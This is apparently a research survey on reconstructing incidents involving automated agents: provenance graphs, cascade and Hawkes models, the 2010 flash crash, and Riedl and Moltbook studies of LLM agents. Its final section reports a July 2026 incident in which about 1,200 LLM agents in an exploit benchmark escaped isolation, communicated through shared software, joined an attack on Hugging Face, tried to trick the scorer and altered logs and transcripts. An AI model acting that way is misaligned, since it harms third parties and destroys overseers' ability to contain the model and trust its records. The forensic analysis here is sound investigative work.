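*Taint tracking*, a method from computer security, is more precise. It marks information from an untrusted source and carries the mark along as programs transform the information. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes NeuroTaint, which extends this to meaning and is intended to preserve the mark when agents summarize information, draw inferences from it or store it in memory. The evidence is still preliminary, and NeuroTaint's results had not been peer reviewed when the survey appeared. Wang and colleagues consider reliable tracking of individual claims through long runs an open problem.

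### Records held by different organizations

Suppose the searcher and the analyst belong to different companies, and the searcher calls its note "file 17" while the analyst calls it "source A". Neither company's graph shows that these are the same entity, so a backward query stops at the boundary between the companies.

PROV provides two relations for joining such records. *Alternate* links two descriptions of the same thing, and *specialization* links a specific description, such as one version of a web page, to a more general one. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a blogger traces an error in a newspaper chart through records that the newspaper, a chart company and a government agency all publish. PROV can record that two identifiers match, but someone still has to discover the match and get access to both logs. The CAT is much stronger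 evidence that shared identifiers work at scale, although it took a legal requirement, about 12 years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

An outsider also has to trust whoever kept the log. Investigators of the July 2026 incident, for example, had to deal with altered and missing records. One proposed safeguard is for each company to deposit a hash of its graph with an independent party. The company would not have to reveal the contents of its messages in advance, but the hash would no longer match if it later deleted or reordered any records. Wang and colleagues found no such protection in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. A matching hash would show only that the records had not changed since the deposit, not that they were accurate or complete to begin with.

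### Channels that nobody recorded

PROV-AGENT captures only the tools and models that a programmer has connected to it. If the searcher saves its note to a shared folder through an unconnected program, and the analyst reads it there, the graph contains no link between the two agents. The analyst's table then seems unrelated to the web page, and a forward query from the page would miss the table, the forecast and the report.

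Execution lineage deals with this by preventing a step from reading undeclared inputs. Its three clean runs in the recruitment task are modest evidence that the restriction works, since the loops usually let irrelevant material in. But the restriction covers only steps inside the system and can't remove what a language model learned in training. An analyst whose model learned Norwick's 2011 population could produce the wrong ratio without receiving the note.

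Measuring how much a record leaves out is hard because the missing events are not in it. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that logs everything, then checking how much of that log the ordinary recording system captures. No benchmark in their survey does this yet. Such a test would cover only the channels its designers thought to log, and agents in real use may find others.

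## Network analysis of cascades among automated actors

A provenance graph shows which inputs each agent received, but investigators often know only which agents were connected and when each one acted. Network analysis uses this information to explain a *cascade*, a sequence in which one agent's action or error triggers actions or errors in others. It can show why a disturbance died out in one system and spread through another, but only if the agents actually influenced each other, which is usually the hardest part to establish.

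### Thresholds and connections

The standard model comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts's 2002 paper *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Each agent has a *threshold*, the share of its neighbors that must act before it does.

Suppose six trading programs, A to F, form a ring, and each monitors its two neighbors. A program stops trading once at least 40 percent of its neighbors have stopped. If A stops, half of B's neighbors and half of F's have stopped, so B and F stop too. C and E follow, then D.

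If B and F are also connected to each other, each of them watches three programs. One stopped neighbor is then only 33 percent of the programs each one watches, which is no longer enough to make it stop.

| Network | First program to stop | Programs that stop in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Any | 6 |
| Ring with B and F connected | A | 1 |
| Ring with B and F connected | C, D or E | 3 |
| Ring with B and F connected | B or F | 6 |

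The extra connection contains a failure that starts at A but not one that starts at B. When B stops first, A stops next, and two of F's three neighbors have then stopped.

Watts called an agent *vulnerable* if the failure of one neighbor is enough to make it fail too. A single failure can spread widely when vulnerable agents form a large connected cluster. Additional connections give a failure more routes to spread, but they also make each agent less likely to fail when one neighbor does, so very sparse and very dense networks both tend to resist cascades. An investigator may find nothing unusual about the first failure in a cascade, because the same failure elsewhere in the network would have gone unnoticed.

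The explanation depends on thresholds that outsiders rarely know. If the programs stopped at 30 percent instead of 40, all six would stop in both networks, wherever the failure began.

### The branching ratio

When only the times of events are available, investigators can try to estimate the *branching ratio* *n*, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. If *n* is 0.8, a first event triggers 0.8 events on average, those trigger 0.64 more, and so on. The mean size of the cascade, counting the first event, is

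1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

The mean cascade size is 5 events for *n* = 0.8 and 20 for *n* = 0.95. It is infinite at the *critical* value, *n* = 1. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) shows that *n* is also the share of events triggered by other events. With *n* = 0.8, an average cascade has one event from outside and four triggered ones.

Few cascades are close to the average size. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*, 45 percent of cascades at *n* = 0.8 end with the first event, and the standard deviation of cascade size is 10. At *n* = 0.95, the figures are 39 percent and about 87, so a cascade of 100 events doesn't need an exceptional cause. When *n* is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the implied mean size, which is 12.5 at *n* = 0.92 and 50 at *n* =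 0.98.

### Estimating triggering from event times

Market data don't show which price change triggered which. Researchers infer this from how events cluster in time, usually with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time *t* = μ + the sum of *h*(*t* − *tᵢ*) over all earlier events *i*

Here μ is the background rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and *tᵢ* is the time of event *i*. The *kernel* *h* describes how strongly an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades, and the area under it is *n*. With a background rate of 0.1 events per second and *n* = 0.8, the average rate is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 events per second. The researcher chooses the μ and kernel that make the recorded times most probable.

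Filimonov and Sornette applied this to data from 1998 to 2010 on a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. Their events were about 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. They fitted an exponentially decaying kernel separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Estimates of *n* rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading.

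A shuffled-time control kept the number of price changes each day but scattered them at random times. The estimates of *n* were clearly lower in the shuffled data, so busier trading alone does not explain the result.

### Have markets always been close to critical?

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found *n* close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They fitted a power-law kernel, which has a much longer memory, over two-month periods.

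To explain the disagreement, they generated artificial data in which *n* was always exactly 1 but the fastest reactions became quicker over the years. When they analyzed these data with an exponential kernel and 30-minute windows, *n* appeared to be below 1 and to rise steadily. This happens because a fixed window captures more of the triggering as reactions become faster, even if the total is constant. With their own kernel, about 68 percent of an event's influence falls within the next 30 minutes if the fastest reactions take one second, and about 88 percent if they take a millisecond. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that short windows probably made their estimates too low.

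*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) replied that long windows cause the opposite error. If the background rate changes but the model assumes it is steady, busy periods are mistaken for triggering. The paper showed that independent events with a changing background rate can produce an estimate near 1 when the true *n* is 0.

Hardiman and Bouchaud later confirmed their result with an estimator that assumes no particular kernel, according to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015). It needs only the mean and variance of the number of events in long windows:

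*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

But a changing background rate can also distort this estimator. Suppose no event triggers another, and half of the windows average 100 price changes while the other half average 300. The overall mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, so the estimate is 0.86 instead of 0. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but this doesn't remove differences between quiet and turbulent days.

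The two groups agree that triggering within minutes became stronger, the finding most relevant to automated trading. It is still unclear whether slower triggering brings the total close to 1, because slow triggering and a slowly changing background produce similar patterns in the event times.

### Influence or similarity?

The same difficulty appears when investigators know who is connected to whom. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey would help Ian only in the first case, but in all three an observer sees two connected people jump.

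Shalizi and Thomas prove that influence is not identifiable from observational network data if unrecorded traits affect both who connects and how they behave. In their example, Ian's friend Joey jumps off a bridge. Joey's jump is evidence of his taste for risk and, because friends tend to be alike, of Ian's too. It therefore helps predict whether Ian will jump, even if Joey has no influence on him. This remains true if Joey jumps first and the investigator accounts for both men's earlier behavior.

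One proposed solution uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence, and an asymmetry in the expected direction still appeared in about 77 percent of them.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate problem from similarity between connected people, who often experience the same events. Both problems can be extreme among AI agents, because thousands may run on the same model and read the same news.

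Suppose two firms have equal numbers of trading agents, one firm using model X and the other model Y, and agents exchange messages only within their own firm. After a certain headline, each X agent has a 90 percent chance of selling during the next hour and each Y agent a 10 percent chance, regardless of any messages. Across both firms, an agent sells 82 percent of the time if its contact sells and 18 percent of the time if its contact doesn't. Since the agents act at different moments, the sales would seem to spread through the network even though no agent influenced another.

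Comparing only X agents removes the illusion of influence, because they sell 90 percent of the time whatever their contacts do. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence can be identified if the data include the traits that drive behavior or the traits that determine connections. Such data are more realistic to collect for AI agents than for people, because an operator can log each agent's model, instructions and tools, and software often assigns connections by a known rule. Outside investigators usually have access to neither the logs nor the rule.

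Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, each person had one of two fixed traits, started with a random choice, and then copied neighbors, who mostly shared that person's trait. One choice became associated with one trait, and later in the same run the association reversed. An investigator who finds that most X agents made the same bad choice could therefore mistakenly blame the model for behavior the agents had copied from each other.

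### Designs that can separate them

Randomized exposure is the most direct solution. If the firms withheld messages from randomly chosen agents and those agents sold just as often as the others, the messages had no average effect on selling. The test will underestimate influence if the agents without messages learn the same information from agents that received them.

When researchers cannot withhold messages, a comparison agent may help them separate influence from similarity. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis that used a third person who was as similar to the subject as the suspected influencer was, but who could not have influenced the subject. Any association between the subject and this third person must come from similarity, so only the additional association with the suspected influencer counts as evidence of influence. For software, a copy of the sending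 agent that runs with the same inputs but has no connection to the receiver would serve well as the comparison.

Shuffled-time controls are easier to use but rule out less. They test whether the timing of events has a pattern that the number of events alone would not produce. Agents that react separately to the same headline also produce such a pattern, and shuffling destroys it along with any effect of influence. A difference from the shuffled data therefore doesn't establish that agents affected each other.

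Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting the network into random halves and testing whether one half's past behavior predicts the other half's next behavior. Because the test ignores connections, it avoids selecting pairs of agents for their similarity. They warn that it may have little power. A common reaction to news would also look like influence if some agents react later than others.

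### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for coordination in a game where agents cannot communicate. Ten LLM agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the sum must match a hidden target. Afterwards, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 173 and every agent makes the same guess, the sum can be 170 or 180 but not 173. To succeed, the agents have to respond differently to the same feedback.

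Riedl looks for *synergy*, which is information that several agents' behavior provides together but not separately. Suppose the next total is too high exactly when one of two agents guesses high and the other guesses low. If high and low guesses are equally common, neither guess alone helps predict whether the next total will be too high, but the two together predict it perfectly.

The main experiment tested each of three prompts on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The first prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

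Riedl compares the results with shuffled versions of the same games. One version swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. Another reorders blocks of rounds in the same way for all agents, which disrupts the sequence but keeps the agents aligned with each other. Because agents that react independently to feedback also produce an ordered sequence, Riedl adds a stricter baseline of simulated agents that use binary search without coordinating.

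The choice of baseline can reverse the result. These are the *p*-values for synergy when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels, with low values indicating more synergy than the baseline explains:

| Prompt | After removing time trends | Compared with uncoordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

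Riedl considers the right-hand column the better test of coordination and attributes the 0.991 partly to sparse data. That is reasonable, but 0.025 is modest evidence when it is one of many tests.

A different measure gives stronger support. The current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only under the third prompt, where the effect was much larger than chance would explain. Because Riedl assigned the prompts, this is good evidence that the prompt changed how groups behaved. But the prompt told agents to complement each other, so the experiment doesn't show that they would find complementary roles without that instruction.

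The tests also provide little evidence about any particular group. Measured by the group's total error, only about 3.5 percent of individual games had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The combined evidence was strong because many games had moderately low *p*-values.

The link to performance is weaker still. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's finding that groups did better only when they combined synergy with redundancy, or overlapping information, but that finding rests on one regression result (*p* = 0.014).

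### Do hubs prevent collective behavior?

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They analyzed about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from 174,458 active agents and compared the platform with five human networks.

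On Moltbook, 93.5 percent of posts received no reply, and a few very active agents dominated the discussions. The Gini coefficient for the number of groups each agent joined was 0.863, compared with 0.205 on Reddit and 0.371 for face-to-face contact at a conference. Lu and colleagues also scored each group on how equal its members were in overall activity, with 1 meaning perfectly equal. Moltbook averaged 0.413, and the human networks that had a score ranged from 0.524 to 0.691.

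Lu and colleagues conclude that highly connected agents, or *hubs*, turn group discussions into broadcasts and prevent shared norms from spreading. They argue that collective behavior is limited by how agents are connected rather than by how capable they are. They support this causal claim with two sets of experiments.

The first consists of 1,040 simulations of 100 simple agents that met in pairs or in groups of three or five. When 5 percent of agents held a norm at the start, about 91 percent held it at the end in the basic pair condition, but 1.6 percent did in groups of three. When 15 percent held it at the start, 97 percent of agents in groups of three held it at the end.

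These simulations don't test the effect of hubs, because every condition formed its pairs or groups at random. An agent in a pair could adopt the norm from one other agent, while an agent in a larger group needed a majority, so the difference in results could come from this change in the adoption rule instead of the grouping. The norm also spread from a small start only in pairs, which does not fit well with the argument that agent societies fail because they lack real group interaction.

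The published rules also don't seem to produce the published results. With 5 adopters among 100 agents, the rules give each remaining agent about a 0.8 percent chance of adopting per round, both in pairs and in groups of three. Agents cannot abandon the norm under these rules, yet the share of adopters in groups of three fell from 5 to 1.6 percent. The program presumably contains a step that the description omits, and that step could cause much of the difference.

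The second set of experiments used 22 language models in pairs, groups of three, groups of five, and groups of five that always included the same hub. The equality score barely varied between models, but the choice of model could not affect it because the score depends only on group membership, which the experimenters assigned. Lu and colleagues also report a score of exactly 0 for pairs, although their definition requires at least three members.

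The agents' behavior, in contrast, depended on the model. Under otherwise identical conditions, almost no agents adopted the norm with one model and almost all did with others, which is evidence that the model matters a great deal. A fairer test of hubs would compare adoption in the two kinds of five-agent group using the same model, but Lu and colleagues base their central argument on the equality scores.

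They also calculate that giving Moltbook the conference's equality score would raise its capacity for group influence by 68 percent. Their formula multiplies by the equality score, and the conference's score is about 67 percent higher, so an increase of about that size is guaranteed. The calculation does not show what would happen on the platform.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Moltbook's feed and ranking system may have caused the pattern, so the study is evidence of very unequal participation on one platform, but it doesn't show that hubs kept norms from spreading. Moltbook's operators could test whether they did by showing randomly chosen, separate communities fewer posts from the most active agents.

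### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Even when a record shows that one program responded to another's work, the meaning of the response may be unclear. Many automated programs, or bots, edit Wikipedia. A *revert* is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the changes made since then.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) built networks of who reverted whom in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over the site's first ten years. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of three times, partly because bots edit much more. The paper interpreted mutual reverts as conflicts, some of which continued for years.

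In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated and extended the analysis. They classified the reverts by reading the edits in context and using the short summaries that bots leave with each edit. They found some real conflicts, but most of the reverts were routine and often productive maintenance.

Redirects, which send readers from one page title to another, show how this happens. Suppose an old title redirects to page B, and an editor renames B to C. A bot updates the redirect to point to C. Months later, another editor changes the name back, and a second bot points the redirect to B again. This restores an earlier version, so the network records a revert between bots. Both bots followed the same rule, and each was responding to an editor's decision.

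To tell this apart from a conflict between the bots, an investigator has to check what changed between the two edits. If nobody had renamed the page and the bots kept switching the redirect between B and C, their rules would conflict.

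## The flash crash of 2010 and its competing explanations

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is probably the best-documented system-level outcome that trading programs have produced. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010), and soon recovered much of the loss. Although regulators had a record of every trade, by account, in the market where the trouble seems to have started, investigators have published several different explanations, some of them years apart.

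### What happened that afternoon

Most of the explanations concern the *E-mini*, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index that trades on one electronic exchange. A contract is worth $50 times the index, and its price moves in steps, or *ticks*, of 0.25 points. A fund called SPY holds the shares in the index and trades on the stock exchanges, so its price and the E-mini's normally move together.

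The timeline below uses New York time. It combines the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), with Senate testimony from the exchange's owner, CME Group (Duffy, 2010).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | E-mini prices fall rapidly while the program sells about 35,000 contracts |
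| Last half-second before 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points on sales of 1,100 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and the exchange's safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1056.75, and the price reaches 1097 within three minutes |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices |
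| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The size and value of the sell order are consistent, since $4.1 billion divided by 75,000 contracts is about $54,667 per contract, which implies an index of about 1,093 at $50 per index point.

Few buyers remained in the last half-second, when selling 1,100 contracts moved the price by 51 ticks, or one tick for about every 22 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that an average of roughly 500 contracts were on offer at the best prices that week, so a sale of that size would usually have moved the price by only a few ticks. According to a letter from CME Group, the price fell the final 6 points in 5 milliseconds, on about 400 contracts of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level.

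CME Group also published trading volumes for the half hour, with SPY's converted to the size of E-mini contracts:

| Time | E-mini | SPY | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 19,935 | 3.7 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 41,181 | 3.9 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 58,653 | 4.2 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 47,431 | 5.8 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 26,791 | 7.7 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 112,800 | 29,505 | 3.8 |

### One large sell order

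The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash with the SEC. Their staffs issued preliminary findings after 12 days and a full report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September. The report does not name the seller, but an unnamed source told the Associated Press that it was the investment firm Waddell & Reed.

The seller's program aimed to trade 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. In the official account, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts it sold, and high-frequency traders then rapidly traded contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. At 9 percent of the average volume, the program would have sold about 1,330 contracts a minute between 2:30 and 2:35, and about 4,460 a minute between 2:40 and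 2:45.

We can write this loop as a formula. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and let *m* be the total number of contracts that change hands for each contract the program sells. Then

volume this minute = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × volume last minute.

The volume levels off at about 1.8 times *B* if *m* is 5, but it grows without limit, as the booksellers' prices did, if *m* is above 11. The quantity 0.09*m* works like a branching ratio. It is hard to measure because E-minis are interchangeable, so nobody can tell from the records whether a contract bought from the program is the one the buyer sold a second later.

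The size of the order doesn't explain when prices turned. At 2:45, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold while prices were falling. If it kept to its target, it sold about 25,000 of them between 2:45 and 2:50, as prices rose.

The five-second pause between these two periods was close to an experimental intervention. Traders could enter and cancel orders during it but could not trade, and when trading resumed, prices did not collapse again despite further selling. This supports the view that buyers were temporarily missing, and counts against the view that traders had simply decided shares were worth less. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the safeguard acts only after an extreme price move, when some rebound may be likely anyway.

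Press reports attributed the crash to the sell order. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the same report that "there was no one culprit", because traders were already nervous about Europe and buyers were becoming scarce before the sell program started. Both readings can be right if the order triggered the crash but would have done much less damage on a calmer day.

### Did fast traders behave differently?

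Kirilenko and colleagues classified over 15,000 accounts by behavior, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, ended those days with small positions relative to its trading volume, and kept its position within narrow limits from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May, so an intermediary that abandoned its usual behavior during the crash stayed in its group.

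They then estimated how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. The table converts their estimates into the number of contracts each group bought or sold when the price fell by one tick.

| Group | Outside the crash | During the fall |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders, same second | Sell 31 | Sell 33 |
| Market Makers, same second | Buy 15 | Buy 1 |
| Market Makers, next second | Buy 1 | Sell 11 |

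Market Makers normally bought as the price fell, but almost stopped doing so during the crash. High Frequency Traders sold as the price fell, about as strongly as before the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not change their trading pattern during the fall.

That conclusion is less precise than it sounds. The fall lasted only 13 minutes, and the estimated change in the fast traders' response has a margin of error of about 14 contracts either way, nearly half their usual response. The whole model explains only about 2 percent of the variation in their holdings.

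A trading pattern can make a crash worse even if it doesn't change during the crash. Bordeebook used the same factor at $23 million as at $100, and the price could not have climbed as it did without that factor. A trader who always sells into falling prices will sell heavily when prices fall a long way. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell significantly further.

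The trading records also show that intermediaries could not absorb enough selling to stop the fall. Their two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more than long-term buyers bought as prices fell. Traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably buying E-minis and selling shares.

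The paper's causal claims became more cautious over the years. In the May 2011 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders had not triggered the crash, but that their responses had made it worse. In the May 2014 version, they wrote that fast traders had "contributed to it by demanding immediacy", that is, by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2017, they declined to draw causal conclusions from their estimates because prices and holdings affect each other. They also disclose that the official account relied partly on their preliminary analysis, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations.

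### A break between linked markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2018), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, examined the connection between the futures and stock markets. When E-minis become cheaper than the underlying shares, *arbitrageurs* buy E-minis and sell the shares, so stock buyers indirectly help absorb a sale of futures. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a sale of 10,000 contracts lowers the price by 1 percent when only futures buyers absorb it, and that stock buyers can absorb three times as much as futures buyers for the same price drop. A sale of 20,000 contracts would then lower the price by 0.5 percent while arbitrage connects the markets, but by 2 percent if arbitrage stops.

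An INSEAD Knowledge article on the study reports that share prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to crash. CME Group's volume figures are also consistent with the markets separating, since E-mini trading rose after 2:45 p.m. while SPY trading fell. The gap was widest during the recovery, however.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The timing makes it unlikely that the mismatches merely followed the crash. But if traders withdrew from many venues because they were worried, their withdrawal could have caused both the mismatches and the falling prices.

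### Orders that were never meant to trade

In 2015, US authorities offered a new explanation when they accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Large false sell orders can make other traders expect lower prices. The authorities alleged that Sarao's orders created a "substantial imbalance" in the E-mini market and contributed to the crash, according to the futures industry association FIA (2015). The US government estimated his profit that day at almost $900,000, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

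Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he admitted manipulating the E-mini market from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. The plea is strong evidence that he spoofed, but neither offense requires proof that his orders caused a crash. The criminal complaint alleges manipulation on separate days through March 2014, so his methods alone were not enough to cause a crash every time. They might still have contributed to the crash on 6 May, when buyers were already scarce.

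Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't test this because their records contain only completed trades, and a successful spoof order is never executed. The exchange had the necessary records. Duffy told the Senate in May 2010 that the exchange's staff had reviewed activity covering more than three million system messages. Charges followed almost five years later, and the law firm Hagens Berman attributes them to an outside whistleblower it represented. The firm has an interest in that account, but if it is accurate, much of the delay came from not knowing what to look for.

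### Crashes in simulated markets

Simulations can test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce a crash. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) rebuilds a 2012 agent-based model by Paddrik and colleagues. Its traders follow very simple rules and are divided into the types that Kirilenko and colleagues identified. The selling pressure comes from a distressed seller, which has a larger role in the 2018 version.

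In this model, such traders and a forced sale are enough to produce a crash. This does not independently confirm what happened on 6 May, because the traders' behavior was fitted to data from that day. Records of cancelled orders or of another crash would provide a stronger test.

In a different model, described in *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014), high-frequency traders themselves cause crashes by widening the gap between buying and selling prices and by concentrating on the selling side at the same time. Faster order cancellation made these crashes more frequent but shorter. The title of *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) suggests another cause, in which traders' borrowing helps to start a crisis.

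Records from 6 May show that the real fast traders were net buyers for much of the fall and sold heavily only near the end, so the mechanism in *Rock around the Clock* fits the final moments better than the first ten minutes.

### Which explanations conflict

The explanations mostly concern different parts of the crash, and they differ in which of the four opening questions they answer.

| Explanation | Role in the crash | Question it mainly answers | Time to appear | Data it needed |
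|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sell order | Trigger | What happened, and which component mattered | 5 months | Regulators' trading records |
| Intermediaries' behavior | Amplifier | How the fall grew | 5 months for a draft, 7 years for publication | Every E-mini trade over four days, by account |
| Broken arbitrage | Precondition, and possibly an amplifier | Under what conditions it could happen again | About 6 years or less for a draft, 8½ years for publication | The seller's trades and prices on several venues |
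| Spoofing | Contributor to the imbalance | Which component mattered | Nearly 5 years | Cancelled orders linked to a trader |
| Simulations | Possible mechanisms | Under what conditions crashes occur in a model | 2 years or more | Descriptions of trader behavior |

The sell order, the intermediaries' limited capacity and the spoofing could all have been necessary, in which case none of them was the sole cause of the crash. The official report and the 2017 paper can also both be right about fast traders, since traders can make a fall worse without changing their behavior.

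The data company Nanex claimed that the large seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely trigger for the crash. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. The seller's own records can settle this disagreement, and they support Menkveld and Yueshen's finding.

The role of arbitrage is harder to settle. In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to stocks, which means arbitrage between the two markets was working. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that it broke down. Both can be true if arbitrage worked at first and broke down shortly before 2:45. Checking this requires the same traders' orders in both markets, with precise times. For a crash today, the Consolidated Audit Trail would provide the stock orders, but it doesn't cover futures.

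Better records can only partly show how much Sarao contributed to the crash, because that depends on what would have happened without him. The exchange could replay the day's orders with his removed, but the other traders' recorded orders would still include their reactions to him. Investigators would also need the other traders' programs, to see how those programs would have traded without his orders.

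Kirilenko and colleagues point to the sudden price swings in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 as another case to study with the same methods. A similar crash without an unusually large seller or spoofing would show that neither is necessary for a flash crash, even if both contributed to the one on 6 May.

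## Reconstructing the July 2026 incident with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of LLM agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

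Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices and published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one is the chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research. They could see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, whereas investigators of the flash crash could see what each account traded but not why. However, there was far too much reasoning for three people to read.

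### From board entries to a sequence of events

OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most were fragments of files. The investigators identified 5,855 files, which were split across 1,048,169 entries. Counting each file once, they found about 69,000 messages and files, and they estimated that the entries they could not sort contained a few thousand more.

The other main source was about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Wijk and colleagues traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, because a message often made little sense unless they knew what its writer was doing. They sorted the messages by type using text patterns, then had a language model sort them by project. The model often confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to alter logs, so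 the researchers merged those two categories.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbors. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test overrepresents stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. The method is therefore accurate enough to date the phases of the attack, but not always to tell which of two agents discovered something first.

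### Checking for missing agents

To estimate how much activity on the board their dataset missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts have gaps, they record only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

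The first figure is stated with slightly too much confidence, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 94.5 percent. The check also covers only agents that posted to the board, so it would not reveal a missing agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting.

An earlier version of this check led to a larger set of transcripts. At first, the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the writers of three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them, then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board. The investigators discovered only from this larger set that agents had altered some transcripts. They also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase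 was the name of an important coordinator.

### How much did one coordinator matter?

This coordinator took over research from the agent that had founded the board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of the board's total while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on. Wijk and colleagues traced these chains for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15 to 49 percent.

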